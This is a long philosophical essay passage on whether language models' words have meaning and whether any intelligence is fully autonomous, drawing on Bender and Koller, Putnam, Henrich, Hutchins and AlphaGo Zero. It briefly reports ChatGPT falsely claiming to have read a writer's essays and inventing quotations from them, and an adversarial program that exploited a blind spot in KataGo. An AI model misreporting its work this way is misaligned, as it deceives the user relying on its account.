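The sociologist Harry Collins has argued for decades that using a language requires membership of a society. Speakers constantly have to judge what is appropriate in situations no rule covers. The standards for these judgments belong to the group, they keep changing, and nobody has written them all down. People absorb them by living among other speakers. Collins concluded in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that no computer would become fluent in a natural language unless it was fully embedded in human society. One of his tests was copy-editing. A good editor corrects a misspelling but leaves it alone if the writer is making a joke about spelling, and telling the difference requires a feel for what people find funny.

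Collins also drew on his own experience. He spent many years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves, but did no physics himself. In a 2006 trial, physicists compared his written answers to questions about the field with a specialist's, and they failed to pick out the specialist. So for Collins, fluency comes from taking part in a group's conversation and doesn't require handling the equipment.

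This makes his position vulnerable to language models, which have learnt from an enormous amount of human conversation and are now fluent. Collins can reply that their fluency came from a society they haven't joined, and that it will become dated as that society changes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists the lack of persistent learning during use among the differences between current models and people. But an emigrant who has spoken to nobody from home in forty years also uses dated expressions, and her words still have meaning. Even if Collins is right about what it takes to remain fluent, it doesn't follow that everything said outside the society is meaningless.

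### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. As part of their argument, they imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.

1. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns.
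2. After listening for a long time, O can predict quite accurately how B will reply to A. It cuts the cable and begins answering in B's place.
3. Small talk goes well, because A's messages resemble earlier ones.
4. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how it works. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it remembers how B reacted to earlier inventions and sends praise. A may be satisfied.
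5. An angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. O has nothing useful to send. Here it would give itself away, if A survived long enough to notice.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus called O listens to people's messages on an undersea cable. O encounters only the expressions, and however long it listens, nothing on the cable connects the word "coconut" with coconuts.

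The bear example supports a prediction that O will eventually fail, while the catapult example is meant to show that O understands nothing even when it succeeds, because A supplies all the meaning. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still defends the second claim. She argues that people make sense of language by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, so they have to imagine a mind behind the words. This works well when a person wrote the words, but she thinks it leads readers of a chatbot's output to imagine a mind that isn't there.

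O also shows why the questions of meaning and mattering are separate. It is a living animal that can presumably be hungry or afraid, so many things matter to it. But if Bender and Koller are right, it doesn't know what any of the words on the cable mean.

### Words with a history

*Semantic externalism* is the view that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop it in the 1970s, gave the example of people who can't tell an elm from a beech. When such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false. So her word "beech" refers to beeches, even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms. It refers to them because other people in her community, including experts, use it that way.

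Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet each group was referring to the liquid on its own planet, because that was the liquid its word had always been connected with.

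In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to machines. They compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who sends the same sentence in a text message. The sentence is all Luke knows about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and he got it from a short article that wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke's message is still a claim about Peano, though a false one, so his word refers to Peano, while the ants' tracks refer to nobody. His word refers, despite how little he knows, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

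A language model that has read the same article resembles Luke in this respect. Bender and Koller treat the model's input as bare forms, but these forms have a history of people using them to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's word can refer to Peano even if the model has no experience of him, but only if the model belongs to the right linguistic community. They leave open whether it does, and they do not address whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

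They add the case of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen, which he can reply to. If he wrote "Get me out of here!", most people would think he was speaking their language. This suggests that someone who has learned only from text can still mean things. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and that may be influencing their judgment.

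Putnam himself resisted this conclusion. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he discussed a machine that converses convincingly but has no senses or limbs. He thought its talk of apples no more referred to apples than an ant's accidental drawing of Winston Churchill depicted Churchill. He acknowledged that the machine was connected with apples through its programmers, but thought this connection too weak. A language model has a richer connection, because its words come from millions of people who were talking about actual apples, but externalism doesn't determine how rich the connection has to be for words to refer.

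### Must a speaker intend anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the most direct reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a history is not enough, because speakers must also intend to use words with their established meanings. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If Sita says it because she believes she has seen the animal, and the object turns out to be a cricket bat, she has said something false even if everyone else assumes she meant the equipment, because her intention determines what she said. Borrowing a word also requires an intention. Kripke observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

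Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that speakers can have the relevant intentions without thinking consciously about conventions. A child's intention can consist in the way her concept of bats leads her to say "bat". They argue that language models lack even this kind of intention. Models break text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the sentence is about.

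This is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner describe how a model then revises each token's vector, layer by layer, according to the words around it, so the animal and the cricket bat can have different representations. This removes one of the main reasons for saying that the model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community whose language has exactly the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same parameters as a model of English, so the meanings seem to have made no difference to it. They use this against philosophers who think models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But an externalist can accept the example, because it closely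 resembles Twin Earth, where speakers who are alike on the inside refer to different liquids because their words have different histories.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots. Their explanation is that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. The pretence is useful because the most helpful interpretation of a chatbot's answer is often true.

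Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the claim that meaning requires intentions. A doctor who means to remind his child of a school test sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse tests a patient. The doctor didn't intend to give that instruction, but it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning. Similarly, people who say "tennis bat" when they intend to say "tennis racket" have still used the word "bat", because their mental vocabulary supplied it. Stone and Stojnić conclude that an utterance has meaning if it uses conventional forms with the right history and fits into the conversation in the right way.

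Slips like these show that a particular sentence can mean something its producer never intended, but not that a language could exist if nobody had ever intended anything. The doctor's message used words that other people had long used on purpose. The most plausible view is that a language needs intentions somewhere in its history, but not necessarily in whoever or whatever produces a given sentence.

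That conclusion is difficult for both sides. Those who want machine intelligence to be self-sufficient have to accept that a model's words have meaning only because people named things, talked about them and wrote down what they said. Humanists have to accept that the words do have meaning, even if the model has no body, no experience and no interest in what it writes. Borrowing doesn't distinguish machines from people either, since Luke also got the name "Peano" from other speakers. If every human died and a model went on printing sentences containing the word "elm", the word's history would be unchanged, so on this view the sentences could still be about elms. Their meaning would depend on past human practice, but the practice would not have to continue.

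### Going the whole hog

Some philosophers attribute much more to chatbots than meaningful words. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. Because understanding and answering are connected with other mental abilities, such as knowing things and having goals, Cappelen and Dever attribute these to ChatGPT as well. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

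Much of their case rebuts bad arguments against machine minds. They argue that a system that predicts text may also do more than that, just as a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil and also a work of art. They also argue that poor performance doesn't prove the absence of a mind, since children invent facts and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Both objections are sound, but they only remove arguments against machine minds.

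Cappelen and Dever also reject the demand that a model's words be grounded in direct contact with the world, and they advise readers to ignore the octopus thought experiment. They argued in an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), that external relations to the world determine what an expression is about, so it is a mistake to look for reference in a network's internal calculations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a name such as "Muhammad" has millions of bearers. If the name refers to whoever was the main source of the information in the training data, a chatbot giving one Muhammad his credit score might be referring to a famous boxer.

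Stone and Stojnić agree with Cappelen and Dever that ChatGPT's sentences have meaning, but they think the sentences can have meaning without ChatGPT having a mind. They complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist in. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well on a model of what human raters prefer, and nothing guarantees that this training gives chatbots a stable aim of conveying any particular fact.

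They use a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT in 2025. She gave it links to her essays and asked for help choosing which to send to a literary agent. Without opening the essays, ChatGPT praised them, claimed to have read every word and quoted lines that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that critics can call its claims false only if its sentences meant something. The case is awkward for Cappelen and Dever's method, because for a while "it is reading my essays" would have seemed an ordinary observation. It doesn't refute their conclusion, though, because a student who pretends to have read a book also makes up quotations, and pretending requires a mind.

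### Giving a damn

Even if a chatbot's sentences have meaning, it may not matter to the chatbot whether they are true. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, argued that human understanding depends on involvement in a world where things already matter. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people usually deal with things skilfully before they think about them, as when a carpenter reaches for a hammer without first listing its properties.

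Dreyfus used the example of a chair to show how much understanding depends on human life. To understand what a chair is, someone needs to know about sitting, and so about bodies that bend in certain places and get tired. Chairs also belong with tables, meals and desks, and some cultures have done without them. Dreyfus thought programmers could never write all this down as separate facts, because people notice the relevant facts only through needs and habits they don't put into words.

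*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a New Atlantis review of Erik Larson's 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simpler example. The reviewer's coffee mug holds coffee, would break if it fell from the window and played no part in the French Revolution. When a draught blows through the room, the only relevant fact about the mug is that it can hold down papers. The reviewer sees this at once, without checking the other facts, because he doesn't want to lose his papers.

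John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that understanding ordinary language often requires having something at stake. A reader who has never cared about his reputation can follow a story about a man who loses his and leaves town, but he may not understand why the man leaves. Haugeland accepted that a computer's symbols can have meaning if people can interpret them systematically, but he didn't think this showed that the computer understood them as people do.

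Some philosophers reply that machines can have a stake of their own. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files recording beliefs, desires and plans. An agent consults these files when deciding what to do, so a recorded desire plays much the same role in its behaviour as a desire does in a person's. Cappelen and Dever likewise reject the argument that a system must be able to feel pleasure to want anything, and dispute the claim that nothing could be better or worse for ChatGPT.

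An agent may have a desire in a thin sense if a stored goal guides its behaviour. For example, if a file says that the agent wants to organize a party, the agent sends invitations. If someone replaces "party" with "funeral" in the file, the agent will organize a funeral instead, and it isn't obvious that it has lost anything. A person whose plans fail, by contrast, may lose money or feel disappointed or lonely. Whether a machine could lose something in this way is partly a question about consciousness and wellbeing, which we can't settle by working out what its words mean.

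A fox cares about food and its cubs without taking part in human society. Haugeland's objection that computers don't care about anything therefore shows at most that a machine needs something at stake, which might come from a life quite unlike a human one. Dreyfus has a better case for a specifically human requirement, because chairs and reputations matter in the ways they do only within human lives. His argument supports the claim that a machine would need to share in human life to care about things as people do, but not that it would need to do so to care about anything at all.

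### Predictions that failed

Critics of AI have often combined claims about meaning with predictions about performance, and many of these predictions were wrong. The oldest is by Descartes, whom Millière and Buckner quote as saying that no machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer" to whatever people said to it. Chatbots now routinely give such answers, and they reliably pass short versions of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

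Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that a statistical model could not capture grammar, because it would rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as unlikely as the same words in reverse. Researchers have since tested models on phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", where the correct next word is "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Models usually get this right. When experimenters erase the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, it gets worse at choosing the right verb form, so it was evidently using that information. Millière and Buckner caution that these results are weak evidence about how children learn grammar, since models are trained on far more words than any child hears.

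Dreyfus has a mixed record. He was right in 1965 to reject predictions that a computer would be world chess champion within a few years, and right that hand-written rules would not produce common sense. A chess program called Mac Hack then beat him, though he protested that he had never said computers would always play badly. His later view of neural networks, which include language models, has held up less well. In the 1990s he argued that a network could not generalize from its own experience as people do without human needs and something like a human body. Language models have neither, yet they generalize in recognizably human ways across a wide range of topics. Dreyfus made an exception for networks whose trainers teach them the right associations, and language models may have learned those associations from human writing.

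Collins's prediction about fluency also failed, unless learning from a society's texts counts as being embedded in it. Bender and Koller's prediction about the bear failed too. They gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got no usable advice. Today's chatbots offer sensible suggestions, partly because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas O had heard only two islanders talking. The New Atlantis reviewer's claim that deep learning had made little progress on common sense is also out of date, at least for problems that people can describe in words. But a user who tells a chatbot about the draught and the loose papers has already picked out what matters, so a good answer is weaker evidence of common sense than it seems.

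Newer lists of AI failures may also become outdated. Wiltsche and Archer, in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, write that language models can't reliably count the objects in a simple picture or explain why nobody can push a ball through a wall. Chatbots can now easily explain the ball example. Wiltsche and Archer's main claim, which doesn't depend on these examples, is that language and mathematics let structures of meaning exist outside the people who produced them, so a machine can work with those structures without thinking as people do.

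Several other claims about meaning would also hold even if a machine never made a mistake. The rule-following argument concerns what makes an answer correct, and a perfect record of answers would still fit more than one rule. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a chatbot's true and useful sentences have meaning, so better sentences would not change their minds. Bender can say the same about the praise for the catapult. Haugeland's claim that computers don't care may be true of a machine that understands stories well enough to pass any examination on them, although he expected the lack of care to show. But critics who defend their view this way can no longer use it to predict that machines will fail, because they have accepted that a chatbot could lack meaning or concern and still answer every question well.

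## Is any intelligence fully autonomous?

The pluralist objection doesn't depend on whether a machine understands words or cares about anything. Pluralists ask where its abilities came from and who keeps them going. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth and colleagues argue against autonomy by making four main claims:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to solve useful problems and to plan how to reach desired ends.
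2. In human beings, this capacity belongs mainly to cultures and cooperating groups.
3. Every system has limited computing power, so it will usually do better by communicating with other systems than by working alone.
4. Calling a system autonomous hides the labour and engineering that make it work.

They conclude that intelligence is a social quality, and that machines with anything like human intelligence will need other agents and a collective memory.

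Siddarth and colleagues define intelligence by what they think most attempts to define it have in common, and their definition is close to the standard model. It doesn't specify who or what can be intelligent, so a lone inventor and a research laboratory could both qualify. The case for collective intelligence therefore depends on the evidence about culture, cooperation and computing. Siddarth and colleagues claim only that intelligence is not *primarily* a property of individuals, so even if they are right, individuals may have some intelligence of their own.

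### What people learn from each other

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers copied the local habit of eating nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. They probably left out the steps that make it safe, and they grew weaker and died while eating plenty of it. They were no less clever than the people around them, but they lacked a recipe that others had worked out over generations.

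Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that a society can lose skills if it has too few people to learn from. His example was Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared.

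In Henrich's model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount *α*. But they make different mistakes, and *β* measures how widely their results vary. Occasionally someone makes a lucky mistake and becomes better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies them. The average skill of the group, *z*, changes in each generation by

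Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has more chances of a lucky mistake, so it can maintain harder skills. Skill improves only if

*N* > *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

Suppose making barbed arrows has an *α* of 8.5 and a *β* of 1. Average skill rises by about 0.37 per generation with 4,000 learners but falls by about 1.02 with 1,000. An easier skill with an *α* of 5, such as making a throwing club, improves in both groups, though more slowly in the smaller one. This matches what Henrich saw in Tasmania, where people kept and even refined their stone tools while more complicated equipment disappeared. He estimated that Tasmania had about 800 adult learners of any one skill when Europeans arrived.

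Other archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave up some equipment because they didn't need it in their climate. Henrich replied by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or colder climate and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians used nets, bows, harpoons and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice Tasmania's population, and its people stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

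Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They cited studies suggesting that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best practitioner in the population. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill if people learnt only from a parent or copied whatever was most common. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If people copy the best practitioner only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the critical population size stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether people seek out the best practitioners often enough for the model to apply.

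Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that a less skilled society must switch to simpler tools. A village whose nets now catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 might keep using nets, practise more or trade for food. Henrich counts a skill as complex if it is hard to copy, but Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population matters much less if complexity instead means how far the parts of a tool depend on one another.

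The evidence from real groups is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier planes. Only those who saw one plane improved over the generations, and they improved about as much as people practising alone. The others may have had too much to remember. The same paper cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian decline itself, because the islanders still made complex stone tools, clothes and canoes after they lost their simple bone tools.

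The pluralist argument doesn't depend on Henrich's model being right. Critics who think children learn mainly from their parents still think children learn from other people. The claim that human abilities depend on culture is therefore much safer than the claim that bigger populations are cleverer. However, the paper planes illustrate that culture also depends on individuals who can try something and notice whether it worked.

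### Problems too big for one person

People also depend on each other while they are solving a problem. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described an example in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), based on his time with the navigation team of a United States Navy ship. When the ship was near land, the team had to find its position every few minutes:

1. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sighted landmarks and measured their bearings, the directions in which they lay.
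2. They telephoned the bearings to a third sailor, who wrote them in a log.
3. A fourth drew a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship was roughly where the lines crossed.
4. The sailor at the chart predicted where the ship would be next, and the team chose landmarks for the next round.

No one sailor did all the work of computing the ship's position. Hutchins argued that the team as a whole computed it and had abilities its members lacked. The chart contributed too, since it recorded more measurements than one sailor could make in a lifetime.

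When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the sailors could measure only the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. They now had to calculate each true bearing as

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

where deviation corrects for magnetism in the ship and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. They divided the additions between them in one way after another, until they settled into an efficient routine that nobody had planned. Hutchins concluded that the team had found the solution before any of its members understood it.

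This is good evidence that a group can be intelligent in its own right, but it doesn't show that a navigator's intelligence always belongs to a group. Far from land, where there is more time, one sailor on the same ship could do the job alone. That sailor would still use a chart made by others, but would not need anyone's help to read it.

Siddarth and colleagues also cite research by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning developed mainly for exchanging and judging arguments with others. One of the best examples is a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that about 9 per cent of people solved it alone, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If each person had a 9 per cent chance, a group of six would include at least one solver only about 43 per cent of the time, so discussion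 must have done more than spread the right answer from someone who already had it.

The claim about limited computing power is meant to apply to machines too. Siddarth and colleagues give the example of a student choosing courses for one term. They write that listing all her preferences between timetables would take more space than all the computers on the planet have. That looks like an exaggeration. If she chooses five courses out of 300, there are about 20 billion combinations, and a ranked list of them would fit on an ordinary hard disk. But no student could compare 20 billion timetables, and most practical problems have far more possible solutions.

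The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the same point in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, drawing on the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. People can't process all the information that bears on their decisions, so they rely on markets and organizations to process some of it for them. When the price of flour rises, a baker will use less flour without knowing whether a drought or a rail strike caused the increase.

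Siddarth and colleagues think limited computing power also makes autonomous systems vulnerable to *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once people or machines try to maximize it. Nobody can list everything that matters about a hospital, and a program told only to shorten its waiting list might remove patients who miss a phone call. If the program has to keep consulting doctors and patients, they can object before it does much harm. Groups can also focus too narrowly on a measure, as when schools full of conscientious people teach to the test, but a group usually has some members who notice and complain.

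A machine gains by consulting others if they know something useful and asking them takes less effort than working out the answer. A pocket calculator, for example, gains nothing by asking its owner to check a multiplication. Even when consulting others is sensible, a system may still be able to work alone, though less well.

### The work behind a machine

Siddarth and colleagues support their claim about hidden labour with studies published between 2010 and 2019, mostly before companies sold chatbots. More recent reporting also supports the claim. In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya were labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used their labels to build a filter that made ChatGPT less likely to produce such material. In 2025, the *Guardian*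 reported on contractors in the United States who rated the answers of Google's chatbot, some of them for $16 an hour and under increasingly tight time limits.

All of this work happens before a user types a question. In other cases, people work unseen while a system is in use. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where cameras and sensors record what customers take, appeared to need no cashiers. The Information reported in 2024 that people in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this description of the reviewers' work.

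Both kinds of labour affect who deserves credit and pay, but they affect operational autonomy differently. If the report about Amazon's shops is right, people were doing part of the job that customers attributed to the machine, as with the chess Automaton. By contrast, once ChatGPT's filter has learnt from the workers' labels, it can block a violent passage without anyone in Kenya reading it. The company will probably need more labels for the next version, but the filter can work by itself even if the company depends on data workers.

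Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues more broadly that all AI involves human cognition, because she defines AI as any relationship in which people appear to hand some of their mental work to a machine. Her examples include the alarm clock, which replaced people like Mary Smith, who woke London dockers in 1931 by firing a peashooter at their windows. Guest asks whether each machine replaces, enhances or displaces a human skill. She classes an abacus as enhancing arithmetic and a chatbot as displacing companionship, which she considers harmful.

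Guest writes that machines without a "human-in-the-loop" will never exist. Yet in her comparison of machines, she lists no such human for the calculator or the alarm clock. She can explain this by distinguishing the user, who sets the alarm, from hidden workers, such as those who label data. Every machine of the kind she discusses has a user, or at least someone who started it. But this follows largely from her definition of AI as a relationship with people, and it doesn't establish how long a machine can run unattended.

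### Models as libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) offers an alternative to thinking of language models as independent minds. It groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information gathered by others. Evans, a sociologist, also co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*.

A *cultural technology* in their sense passes on what people have learnt, as a library does. A *social technology* also summarizes and reorganizes information so that large numbers of people can act on it. A market price, for example, reduces many facts about supply and demand to one number, losing most of the detail. Large models similarly compress enormous amounts of text and images, and can recombine what they compress, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. On this view, someone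 who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is getting indirect help from thousands of earlier applicants and from the workers who rated the model's answers.

This explains well why models know so much and why they do best on subjects that many people have written about. Farrell and colleagues also use it to deny that large models are intelligent agents. They say that the models have no conception of truth and only sample text, and that making them larger won't change this. Their conclusion that models aren't agents needs a separate argument. A lawyer's knowledge also comes from earlier lawyers, and much of her work is adapting their documents, but she is still an agent. A language agent with stored goals and plans can also use culture and act on it, and whether it is a good agent depends on how it does so.

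Farrell and colleagues also disagree with the strongest versions of pluralism. They say that individual people can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, and that cultural technologies would be useless without these abilities. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have them too. So they think current models depend on human culture, but that other possible intelligences might not depend on it in the same way.

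### Three kinds of dependence

The statement that no intelligence is fully autonomous can mean at least three things. It may mean that every intelligence needed others to come about (*origin dependence*). It may mean that every intelligence needs others to keep working or to keep counting as intelligent (*continuing dependence*). Or it may mean that depending on others is part of what intelligence is, as having a spouse is part of being married.

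Origin dependence is nearly a truism. People have parents and teachers, machines have makers, and the only clear exceptions are imaginary, like the chess player made by chance. This kind of dependence rules out self-sufficiency, and it matters when a company takes sole credit for a product built on other people's writing. But engineers can accept it and still hope to build a machine that needs no supervision.

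Continuing dependence on other people varies from one ability to another. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone on a Pacific island from 1704 to 1709. When his gunpowder ran out, he taught himself to catch goats by running them down. Woodes Rogers, the captain who rescued him, reported that he had become very good at it but had forgotten so much of his language that the crew could scarcely understand him. Selkirk could hunt without other people's continuing help, but he apparently needed it to maintain his speech. Henrich's model describes continuing dependence over many generations, in which a society that is too small may gradually lose a skill even if it has skilled members. Neither case suggests that people stop being intelligent as soon as they are alone.

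Some kinds of dependence are also irrelevant to whether an intelligence is autonomous. Selkirk needed oxygen, most of which came from plants and plankton, but nobody would say they took part in his thinking. Likewise, the sailors in Hutchins's navigation team depended on the ship's cook for food, and a computer depends on a power station for electricity, but neither dependence makes the thinking collective. The sailors also depended on each other, because each supplied part of the calculation. Pluralists need to show dependence of this last kind.

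The other kind of continuing dependence concerns what counts as intelligent. A navigator's answer is right only if it matches the ship's actual position, whether or not anyone else aboard is awake. A witty remark, however, needs people who share a sense of what is funny. But that standard can outlast the people who created it, as the standards of Greek tragedy have, so intelligence can depend on a shared standard without depending on anyone's present help.

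If dependence on others is part of what intelligence is, a solitary being can't be intelligent, whatever it achieves alone. Suppose a creature forms by chance on an empty planet and never meets another agent, but finds water, builds a shelter and works out how to store food for the winter. Most people would call it intelligent. It also meets the definition used by Siddarth and colleagues, because it solves useful problems and makes plans that achieve its ends. To deny that it is intelligent, they would have to add a social condition to their definition. Evidence about human beings can't justify that condition, just as the dependence of human flight on engineers doesn't show that birds need engineers to fly.

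A pluralist could reply that words like "intelligent" get their meaning from human life, where capable individuals have always had teachers, so an imaginary creature tells us little. It is fair to warn against relying too much on strange examples, but octopuses are real animals that usually hatch without a living mother to teach them, and biologists call them intelligent without supposing that they have a culture. A pluralist could instead restrict the claim to human intelligence, or to abilities that require a partner, such as conversation. That claim would be easier to defend, but it would no longer cover every intelligence.

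### AlphaGo Zero

The hardest real case for pluralists is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt the board game Go without studying any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes how it worked. Siddarth and colleagues mention the program's predecessor, AlphaGo, as an example of an intelligence unrelated to human intelligence. That description fits AlphaGo Zero better, because AlphaGo first learnt from about 30 million positions in games between people.

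AlphaGo Zero contains a neural network that looks at a position and produces two things, a probability *p* for each possible move and a prediction *v* of who will win. The network starts with random settings and improves as follows:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore.
2. These simulations produce new move probabilities, *π*, which are usually better than the network's first guesses. The program records them, together with the final result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
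3. It adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best earlier version, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

The quantity it tries to make small in the third step is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first part penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The sum, taken over all possible moves, penalizes move probabilities that differ from those found by searching, so the program always has a slightly better player to learn from, which is itself using search. The last part discourages very large values of the network's settings, *θ*.

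In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, using four of Google's specialized chips to the older program's 48. A larger version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its games against top professionals. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves, and later dropped some in favour of its own.

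People still supplied a good deal:

| What people supplied | Do people have to keep supplying it? |
|---|---|
| The rules of Go and a method of scoring | No, the program has its own copy |
| The aim of winning | No, training built it into the network |
| The board as a 19 × 19 grid, with each player's stones in the last eight positions | No |
| The fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value | No |
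| The design of the network and the search, including settings tuned after an earlier run | No |
| Chips, electricity and repairs | Yes |
| Other programs and human players as opponents | Only to measure how good it is |

This list shows clear origin dependence, since it includes Go itself, which people in China invented more than 2,000 years ago, and decades of research on search and neural networks. AlphaGo Zero also lacks goal autonomy, because it can't choose to play chess instead. But its continuing dependence is mostly on what keeps it running, and no person contributes or checks a move while it plays. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a counterexample to any pluralist claim that exceptional skill always rests on a community's accumulated knowledge of the subject.

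Pluralists can still argue that Go is unusual. Its rules are short and complete, and a computer can easily play millions of games and determine for certain who won. A program can't discover a cure for malaria by playing against itself, because nobody can give it a perfect simulation of the human body. For most problems, learning requires experiments, records and other people's reports. This is a good reason not to generalize too quickly from Go, but some more useful activities share its advantages. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof or run tests on code, so programs can learn from their own attempts there too, although people usually choose the problems and write the tests.

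A system that learns alone can also have weaknesses that only an outsider discovers. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learnt mainly by playing against itself. Their program lost to amateurs, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring it into a mistake about encircled groups of stones, which KataGo hadn't learnt to avoid in millions of games against itself. A strong human amateur then learnt the trick and beat KataGo with it. This supports Siddarth and colleagues' more modest claim that systems do better with outside help, but not the claim that they can't do well without it, since KataGo continued to beat almost everyone who played normally.

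### Where a system begins and ends

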